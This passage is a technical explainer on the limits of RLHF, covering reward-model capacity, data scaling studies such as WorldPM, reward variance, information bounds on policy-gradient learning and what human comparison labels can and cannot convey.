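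In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) had models memorise a random label for each short input, which is closer to storing comparisons. Their small models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The table applies all these figures to a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 1.5 billion parameters | Multiple of 15 million bits |
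|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 5.4 billion bits | 360 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 3 billion bits | 200 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 1.5 billion bits | 100 |
| Song and Ye | 0.8 | 1.2 billion bits | 80 |

Even at the lowest figure, a model with about 20 million parameters could hold all 15 million labels.

The real margin is smaller for two reasons. A reward model usually trains on each comparison once or a few times, not 100 times, and it may not store a label after so little exposure. Irrelevant material also reduces capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. The same reduction here would leave 75 million bits, still five times what the labels need.

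The other complication is that a reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which is probably already at capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise it until they reach capacity, and pretraining datasets far exceed that limit. New labels may therefore have to displace some of what the model has stored. But they would displace little, because the labels' 15 million bits are only half a percent of the model's 3-billion-bit capacity.

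### Why spare room is not enough

The policy writes new answers, so the reward model has to learn features that good answers share. If it only memorised the labels, it could not score answers it had not seen.

Suppose the help service's reward model computes 1,000 features of an answer, such as its length and politeness, and takes their weighted sum. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 8,000 bits. Once the company has enough comparisons to set the weights accurately, further comparisons add almost nothing, even though the weights use only a tiny fraction of the model's storage. If no feature reflects whether the refund deadline is correct, no choice of weights will make the model penalise a wrong deadline.

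Training can also change the features themselves, but a label that records only which answer was preferred gives little information about how to build a feature as complicated as "this proof is valid". A larger pretrained model is more likely to have such a feature already, so size can matter even when a smaller model has enough capacity to store the feedback.

Song and Ye showed in a simple setting that how much a model can store does not determine what it learns. They trained models on half of all the division problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and tested them on the other half. For several sets of problems, models slightly too small to store the training labels still got nearly everything right, so they must have learned something more compact than the labels themselves. Somewhat larger models could memorise all the labels but also generalised without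 a delay. Models consistently memorised first and generalised later only above a still larger size. Song and Ye attribute this to larger models memorising faster, since the quicker process tends to come first.

### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest test of reward model size and data quantity is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass through the pairs, and tracked the models' loss on 12 other sets of comparisons during training.

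| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting inserted errors and off-topic or incomplete answers | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective: picking the correct answer in coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following | No improvement on any test | Weak improvement on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved throughout |
| Subjective: matching the preferences of crowdworkers, experts or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

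The smallest model had enough capacity to store the labels many times over, but adding more labels did not help it recognise correct code or mathematics. They did help the largest model, so they contained useful information that the smallest could not extract. This is evidence for premise 2, but the limit is on which features a model can learn rather than how many labels it can hold. The limit also rises with model size, so better reward modelling can raise it.

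The results on the subjective tests look more like a ceiling, because neither more data nor the step from 7 to 72 billion parameters helped. The WorldPM team suspected that the reward models' tastes differed from those of the tests' judges. Early in training, the reward models relied too heavily on length and formatting. They picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer then grew with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. The reward models were becoming less biased towards length, but crowdworkers and GPT-4 often favour longer answers, so this improvement counted against the models on the tests.

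To check this, the team adjusted for length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion one on the crowdworkers' and experts' preferences, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Even after the adjustment, the models did not improve with more data. The team suspects that forum voters' preferences conflict in other ways with those of the people or models that labelled the tests, but leaves the question open.

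A second experiment, in which the team fine-tuned the trained reward models on ordinary preference datasets, supports the idea of a mismatch. With 7,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, prior training on forum votes raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on crowdworkers' preferences from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.9%. The votes had evidently taught the model useful features, but it needed other labels to learn how chatbot users weigh them. In the help service example, a few thousand ratings from the right customers still helped after more votes from the wrong ones had stopped helping.

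The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. StackExchange data gave much better results than Reddit or Quora data on most tests. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone did about as well as pairs from the whole site, even on tests of general preferences.

Most of these tests used fixed answers, not answers from a policy being optimised. The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter policy against two 72-billion-parameter reward models, only one of which had first been trained on the votes. Training on the votes raised the policy's scores on the company's own tests by 1 to 8 points, with the largest gain in coding. The votes were therefore useful for training a policy, but this comparison didn't test whether 15 million votes were better than 5 million.

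*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports smooth gains from pretraining larger reward models. Validation loss fell as a power law in both model size and computing power, with fits that explained about 99% of the variation. Loss can fall smoothly even when gains on particular tasks are very uneven, as the objective tests in *WorldPM* show.

### Small gains from larger models

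Hou and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2024, concluding that RLHF scales much less efficiently than pretraining. When PPO sampled four answers per prompt, the policy trained with their 32-billion-parameter reward model averaged 1.2 points higher across benchmarks than the one trained with the 9-billion-parameter model. With 16 answers, the gap fell to 0.6 points. Sampling more answers improved the policy trained with the smaller reward model, but most of the benefit came from increasing the number from one to four.

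The policies' scores on most reasoning benchmarks also plateaued after a quick early rise, even though the team had more than 200,000 training prompts and the proxy reward kept rising as training went on.

Larger policies gained less from training. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. The gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so an undersized reward model can't fully explain the trend. Hou and colleagues describe this as inverse scaling, but a larger policy starts with higher scores and has less left to gain, so a smaller improvement does not mean a lower peak score.

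Their experiments with reward model data were more encouraging. They labelled solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions as right or wrong, and varied the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. Best-of-n results kept improving as the dataset grew. For a dataset of a given size, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. So these reward models had not reached their capacity, and some apparent saturation in a larger dataset could be due to repetition.

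Studies from 2026 partly overturn the pessimistic result. Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to their story-writing experiments and found that, with judges that answered directly, policy quality rose by 136 Elo points for each doubling of the judge's size. On the usual Elo scale, a 136-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a 14-billion-parameter judge peaked at 1,719 points, almost level with the 1,736 reached by an 8-billion-parameter policy trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge. However, the line is based on only 16 configurations, and larger judges were not consistently better when they reasoned before answering. Among those, the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

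The difference from Hou and colleagues' result may come from the labels. In the story experiments, the same gold judge labelled the training pairs and graded the policies, so a larger reward model could fit the judge's preferences more closely, and the grades would fully reflect the improvement. Hou and colleagues combined noisy human preferences with correctness labels and graded the policies mostly on benchmarks with right answers. Gao and colleagues, who also used a gold model, found clear gains from size too. Larger reward models probably help most when the labels are consistent enough for a closer fit to improve results.

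Later work gives more support to the finding about larger policies. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that increasing a model from 1 to 4 billion parameters made it better at mathematics before reinforcement learning, but did not substantially increase how much it gained from that training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain much more. What a policy has already learned can evidently limit its gain from reinforcement learning more than its size does.

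As data grows, a shortage of capacity should also limit the smallest reward models first. Aouad and colleagues saw no sign of this, since their smallest reward model's gains slowed no sooner than those of the larger ones.

### How much a policy takes in

Early plateaus could also occur because the policy had too few parameters to absorb the feedback or received too little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) distinguishes these possibilities with an argument and an experiment.

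The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. An episode is one attempt by the policy, such as one complete answer. In the simplest version of the method, the update after an episode is

G = S × A

where S is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, and A is the advantage, a number that measures how much better the reward was than expected. S depends on the policy and on the answer it gave. Once those are known, S contains no information about the reward function that training is trying to maximise. All such information reaches the policy through A. If A can take B distinguishable values, one episode therefore supplies at most log₂ B bits about the reward function, however long the answer or large the policy.

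A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per episode, and a score with 256 distinguishable levels gives at most 8. Written demonstrations supply roughly 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token demonstration could provide about 1,000 bits.

Thinking Machines used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to test the prediction that reinforcement learning needs very little storage. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, which at rank 1, the smallest setting, are a single column and a single row. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

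In one experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the model received at most 320,000 bits of feedback. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to hold that feedback. Training only the adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. On a larger and harder set of problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also learned almost identically with adapters of different sizes and with full training.

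The same adapters did run short of capacity when trained on demonstrations. Small ones kept pace with full training at first, but the smaller the adapter, the sooner it fell behind. Learning became less efficient, but the loss did not level off at a fixed floor, so a real shortage of capacity can look like slow learning.

The experiments used rewards for correct answers rather than a learned reward model, and the bound may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning. The bound also limits what the policy learns about the reward function, not how much its behaviour changes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that some people have used such arguments to claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour already present in the pretrained model. If the behaviour is already there, a few bits can have a large effect, because choosing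 one of 1,000 approaches that the policy sometimes takes requires only about 10 bits.

For RLHF, the argument implies that the policy gets little information from the reward model in each episode. If a reward model held 15 million bits of preference information and each episode passed on 1 bit, transferring it all would take at least 15 million episodes. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million episodes. But developers can run more episodes without collecting more human feedback, so this limits the speed of learning without setting a capacity limit.

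It also doesn't explain the plateaus that Hou and colleagues observed. The proxy reward was still rising when the benchmark scores stalled, so the policies had enough capacity and information to keep learning what the reward model scored highly. The plateaus more likely occurred because the reward model's scores no longer tracked benchmark performance.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

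Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee fast training. A ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, and policy-gradient training depends on how large the differences in reward are.

Suppose a policy gives answer y with probability π(y), and training can adjust each answer's probability through its own parameter. Ignoring the KL penalty, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that parameter is

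π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

If the policy gives each of two answers half the time and their scores differ by 1, the slope for the better answer is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If the scores differ by 0.02, the slope is 0.005, so learning starts 50 times more slowly, even though the reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases.

More generally, the squares of these slopes add up to no more than the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers the policy currently gives. This is because each slope contains π(y), and squaring a probability cannot make it larger. When the variance is close to zero, the slopes are too. Razin and colleagues also proved that the slopes cannot quickly recover, since the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum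 time ten times as long.

Multiplying every score by 100 won't solve the problem if the reward model uses most of its range on answers the policy rarely gives. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can still train a policy quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since one that gives clearly different scores to a weak policy's answers may give a strong policy's answers almost the same score.

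The team tested the theory with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a public reward model as the gold model. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of gold-labelled answers from the policy and a public dataset. They also made an artificial reward model by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. The table gives figures for three of the proxies, the gold model and the artificial model, all normalised to the same overall scale.

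| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training against one of the proxies worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the increase in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the dataset's answers. These negative correlations partly reflect the design, because the two perfectly accurate reward models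 also had the lowest variances. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance alone was not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in proxy reward every time, but its low accuracy kept the gold reward from rising as much.

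Low reward variance slows training but does not lower the best quality a policy could eventually reach. When training continued in the first experiment, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore matters more as optimisation goes further. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. Hou and colleagues found that their reward models helped best-of-n more than PPO. Low variance is probably not the main reason, because they divided the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should have removed much of the problem.

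Low reward variance also can't explain why Raychev and colleagues' more accurate story judges often trained worse policies, because those judges picked a winner without giving scores. The same pattern appeared within the training of a single reasoning judge. It agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. The test pairs were stories written by people, while during policy training the judge had to compare stories written by the policy. Razin and colleagues likewise found that proxies with high accuracy on the dataset's answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

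Judges that answered directly may owe part of their advantage to the gold judge used to measure quality, which also answered directly and may have shared some of their biases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by a direct-answer judge began with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. Raychev and colleagues then had a different and much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose those from the direct-answer side in 42 of 80 cases, which shows no clear preference. The comparison between 250 and 300 steps avoids this bias because both versions of the judge reasoned before answering, but it comes from a single series of checkpoints.

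## What a human comparison can and cannot convey

In *WorldPM*, neither more forum votes nor a larger reward model improved how well the model matched crowdworkers' preferences. A reward model cannot learn what its labels do not contain, so the comparisons themselves may cause some limits. Cao argues that such a limit exists because each judgement carries too little information.

### An error floor from limited information

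Cao treats feedback as a message that passes through two stages. A person's values first shape their judgement of an answer, and the person then expresses that judgement as a label. Each stage can lose information, so the label carries no more information about the person's values than the narrower stage lets through. This limit is the capacity, C. A customer of the help service may form a detailed opinion of an answer, but a comparison limits C to one bit.

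Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Suppose a learner has to work out which of V equally likely targets a person has in mind. Naming one of them takes log₂ V bits and the feedback supplies at most C, so at least log₂ V − C bits of uncertainty remain. Now imagine clearing up the rest. It takes at most one bit to tell the learner whether its guess was right and, if the guess was wrong, at most log₂ V more to name the true target. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + (error rate) × log₂ V, which gives

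error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ V

With 1,024 targets and one bit of feedback, log₂ V is 10 and the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The true minimum is higher, because a learner with a single yes-or-no label can make at most two different guesses and so is right for at most two of the 1,024 targets.

Cao's general formula multiplies this floor by the loss from getting the target wrong, which can be small. A complete ranking of ten answers has about 3.6 million possibilities, so a one-bit label leaves a floor of 0.91. But two different rankings may disagree on only one of the 45 pairs, so the formula guarantees only that the learner misorders at least about 2% of pairs.

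The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that collecting more of them cannot lower the floor. This follows from the proof's setup, in which the learner acts on a single label and each label in the dataset comes with a newly drawn target. A dataset of m labels can carry m × C bits in total, but those bits are about m different targets.

The result changes if all m labels depend on the same target. If the labels are independent given the target, they can carry up to m × C bits about it, and the floor becomes 1 − (mC + 1)/log₂ V. The table uses 1,024 targets and one bit per label.

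| Labels about the same target | Fano floor | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 96.9% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes noise-free answers to well-chosen questions, as in a game of twenty questions. Noise increases the number of labels needed but does not restore a permanent floor. A label that is right 73% of the time carries about 0.16 bits, so the Fano floor vanishes after about 56 labels. Xing applies Fano's inequality to the case where all the labels depend on a single target, and gets a floor that falls as information accumulates.

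Cao's assumption is realistic for what one person wants on one occasion. A customer who asks "How do I cancel?" may mean an order, a subscription or a payment. The policy can learn from other customers' ratings which meaning is most common, but not which one this customer intends. The proof also assumes that the visible context gives no information about the target, whereas this customer's account may show a single open order. If neither ratings nor context identifies the target, the company needs more information about it. By Cao's formula, reducing the error rate to 10% with 1,024 targets requires at least eight bits, so the service would have to ask the customer several questions.

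A shared target is realistic for facts and rules that apply to everyone, such as the refund deadline. Information from the ratings then accumulates, unless all the customers lose the same information in the same way, as they would if none of them could see the refund rules. In that case, the floor is permanent. Cao's conclusion therefore holds for a shared target if the labellers all lose the same information, but not merely because each label carries little information.

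### Differences that people do not notice

Xing's model describes such blind spots with one formula. For a pair of answers,

log odds of choosing the first answer = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that a person would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is zero or positive, measures the attention behind the judgement. The default, η, is a pull towards one answer for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or its formatting. The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people examine a choice only as closely as the effort seems worth.

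With β = 1 and no default, 55% of people choose the better answer when the gap is 0.2. The same share choose it when the gap is 2 and β = 0.1. The Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs a gap of 0.2, even though the second has a much larger difference that people find hard to see. The distinction matters a great deal for a policy, because choosing the worse answer in the second pair loses ten times as much value.

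Xing proved that deciding which of two answers is better with an error rate of at most α takes at least 4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²) labels, where δ is the size of the gap. The table applies this bound to a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%, and also gives the number of labels a simple majority vote would need.

| Attention β | Share choosing the better answer | Minimum number of labels | Labels for a majority vote |
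|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 320 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 32,400 | about 108,000 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

A reward model does not need all these labels for a single pair, because every pair with the same kind of mistake adds evidence. With ten million ratings, the help service could learn about a mistake that customers barely notice, even if only one rating in fifty involved it. Collecting more ratings therefore helps if customers notice a mistake even slightly, but not if they don't notice it at all.

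When people fall back on a default, such as choosing the answer that sounds more confident, their ratings can favour the worse answer. Suppose each point of quality adds β = 0.1 to the log odds of an answer being chosen. One answer is better by 1 point, but the other sounds more confident, which adds 0.3 to the log odds of choosing it. The log odds for the better answer are then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and only 45% of customers choose it. Collecting more ratings reduces the reward model's uncertainty but still leads it to score the confident answer higher.

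It is impossible to tell from choices alone which of these is happening. Xing proved that any set of rewards, with any levels of attention, fits the observed frequencies exactly for some set of defaults. Suppose people choose one answer 60% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 0.4. They may be paying full attention to a reward gap of 0.4, or faintly noticing a gap of 4. The popular answer may even be worse by 1 point but have a default of 1.4 in its favour. If the developer can rule out defaults, for instance by shuffling the order and matching the formats, then the answer most people choose is the better one as long as they pay any attention, but the size of the gap is still unknown.

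Xing also looked for uneven attention in an existing experiment where the right answer was known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. How strongly their choices followed the true difference varied sixfold from person to person, though differences in eyesight and effort also contributed to this variation. The choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times revealed some information. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

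### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can distort the rewards a Bradley–Terry model learns, even if there are no defaults and most people choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C but barely notice what makes A better than either. The table shows a version of this example in which the three pairs are equally common in the data.

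| Pair | True gap | Attention β | People who choose the better answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first because the fit matches each answer's overall share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. A policy trained on these scores would therefore prefer B, even though B loses to A more often than it wins.

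More labels would only confirm the percentages, but the company could still detect the problem. If one score per answer were enough, the log odds for A over B and for B over C would sum to the log odds for A over C. Here they sum to 2.4, while the log odds for A over C are 0.4. The company could also get the right order by ranking the answers by pairwise majorities. The failure in this example therefore comes from reducing the comparisons to one score per answer, not from the comparisons themselves.

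Real votes show a similar but small inconsistency. Xing analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores can reproduce 4.2% of the pattern in these votes, measured in squared log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and it reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of simulations.

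So single scores describe these votes well, though not perfectly. The evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each model (p = 0.06). The excess was largest for coding prompts, where checking an answer takes the most effort, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference between subjects. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from many users and prompts could also explain the excess. If three users rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, even though each user is consistent.

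### Order without size

Even a noise-free comparison from a perfectly attentive annotator shows only which answer is better, not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that this matters with just two policies and two prompts. One policy answers the first prompt better, and the other answers the second better. Choosing between them requires knowing which improvement is more valuable, and comparisons of answers to the same prompt can't show that.

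Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculated how much this can reduce quality. They assume that a pretrained model already has a set of strategies for answering, and that further training only determines which strategy it uses for which question. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

In a version of their example adapted to the help service, the service can't distinguish three customers and must choose one style of answer for all of them. Each number is the value of one style to one customer, where x is between 0 and 1.

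| Style | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Full legal rules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short answer with the main exceptions | x | x | x | 3x |

The answer with exceptions is everyone's second choice, whatever x is. It is the best style if x is 0.9, with a total of 2.7, and the worst if x is 0.1, with a total of 0.3. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so any training method that uses only them must make the same choice in both, and that choice will be badly wrong in one. A Bradley–Terry model gives the short answer the highest score.

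Zhao and colleagues proved that for any pretrained model and any method that learns only from comparisons, there is some measure of quality by which the best available policy beats the trained one by a factor of order √S, where S is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, that factor is 10, up to a constant. The result holds even with unlimited noiseless labels, unlimited computing power and the freedom to choose new comparisons during training.

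This is a worst case, and the theorem does not show how often real tasks come close to it. The result also depends on the policy having to treat different questions alike. If the policy could recognise each customer's needs, it could use that customer's favourite style, and the order of preference would be enough. This is why quality can grow without limit in the mathematical model behind the square-root law, where the policy only has to find the best answer to each prompt.

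Noise in people's choices can make comparisons more informative. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model, a larger majority means a larger gap in value between two answers, so repeated comparisons reveal the size of the gap as well as the order. But the developer has to know the exact rule that connects gaps to frequencies. If people instead choose each answer in proportion to its value, answers worth 1 and 0.5 produce a 67% majority, and so do answers worth 0.1 and 0.05, so the developer cannot tell from the votes which question has more at stake. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loss under this rule can reach order S. Uneven attention, as in Xing's model, also breaks the link between frequency and size.

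The team thinks this problem helps explain why RLHF has improved reasoning less than training on checkable answers has. Good reasoning often involves backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider a step. Backtracking usually turns out to be unnecessary but sometimes corrects an answer, so it resembles the style that is everyone's second choice. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, the researchers selected two correct answers, only one of which contained backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the labeller, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

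The experiment shows how comparisons could discourage a useful habit, but it exaggerates the effect. Both answers were always correct, so the test left out cases where backtracking determines whether the answer is right. The experiment also involved no people, and the team did not train a policy on the resulting preferences. Their theory suggests a remedy that needs fairly few absolute ratings. The number required to keep the loss within a constant factor grows only with the square of log S.

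### Disagreement and hidden context

The three customers in the example want different things, and the reward model's input doesn't identify which of them is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including the labeller's identity, mood and interpretation of the instructions.

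They proved that a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data on evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Ranking by Borda count is what put B ahead of A in Xing's example. The Borda count is also a well-known voting rule that voters can manipulate, so labellers who want a particular outcome can gain by misreporting their preferences.

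People can disagree a great deal without misleading the reward model, depending on the form of their disagreement. Suppose each person's taste adds a random deviation to each answer's average value. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the correct order of the average values under mild conditions.

Human comparisons can mislead when some people have much more at stake than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, but most users have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to each low-income student and inconveniences everyone else by 1 point. If 20% of users have low incomes, including it raises average value by 0.2 × 20 −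 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour the answer without it, so the reward model scores the answer with it 1.4 points lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for turning comparisons into scores will misorder the average values of some population, even with unlimited comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that populations with very different interests can produce identical comparisons, and derives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to be preferred at least half the time against any other policy, achieves that bound. A better method can therefore reduce the loss from missing information but not eliminate it.

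Developers can create hidden context themselves. Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons has one part in which people chose the more helpful answer and another in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

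| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model mixed the two standards because its training data didn't record which question the labellers had been answering. The team then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they ranked answers by the low end of that range, the harmful answer came out ahead in only 13.4% of cases, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The question each labeller answered was easy to record, and a developer who kept that information could train a separate model for each standard, but labellers' private reasons are much harder to collect.

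### How often people agree

Published agreement rates vary widely. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which asked people to compare reconstructions of scientific figures, independent annotators agreed on 59% of the 154 pairs that more than one had judged. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students comparing answers in Chinese agreed nearly 80% of the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), with 40,476 comparisons, reports a weighted kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily.

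Agreement between annotators can be high partly because their work was carefully reviewed. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset, the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after reviewers checked the annotations. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a kappa of only 0.39 using the individual annotations behind that dataset, including pairs that the public version omits because of strong disagreement. For MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, the kappa was 0.27.

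People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A person who picks a given answer with a probability of 80% each time would be this consistent. Two people with identical preferences who each chose this way would agree equally often, so an agreement rate of 60% or 70% does not prove that people want different things. Judgements of "slightly better" were the least consistent, and mistakes about such pairs usually do little harm.

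With only a few labels per pair, a developer can't easily distinguish real disagreement from occasional labelling mistakes. If opinion is evenly split, three labellers will still all agree a quarter of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions and found that people were often deeply divided.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined why annotators disagree. In their samples, tastes or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements. Preferences about answer length contributed to about 40%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or weighed differently, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Reward models' scores largely failed to reflect whether annotators disagreed. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels separated the answers by 1.57 points when annotators agreed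 on the better one and by 1.22 when they disagreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice did not solve the problem.

### Errors that lean one way

Disagreement is most harmful when the errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this in two datasets of ratings. In one, a person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests were worded differently but meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

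The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise, so averaging the ratings would not remove it.

Random errors could produce the same bias on a scale with fixed ends. If a request deserves a harm rating of 95, a careless rating can fall far below that but can't rise far above it, so the inconsistent annotators could give lower ratings on average without having more permissive views. The average is biased either way, but the remedy may differ. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. Comparisons are less vulnerable to this effect, because a labeller who sometimes picks at random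 moves the split towards 50–50 but does not reverse the majority.

Comparisons also provide no information about answers that nobody is shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, which supports Cao's assumption that different labels can reflect different targets. But the values expressed in 21 language models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

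The models' answers were too similar to reveal this variety. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from the same model included one with traditional values. When the researchers asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and standard training methods then learned such preferences much better. A company that compared only ordinary samples could collect millions of ratings without learning that some customers preferred other kinds of answers.

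### Which errors averaging removes

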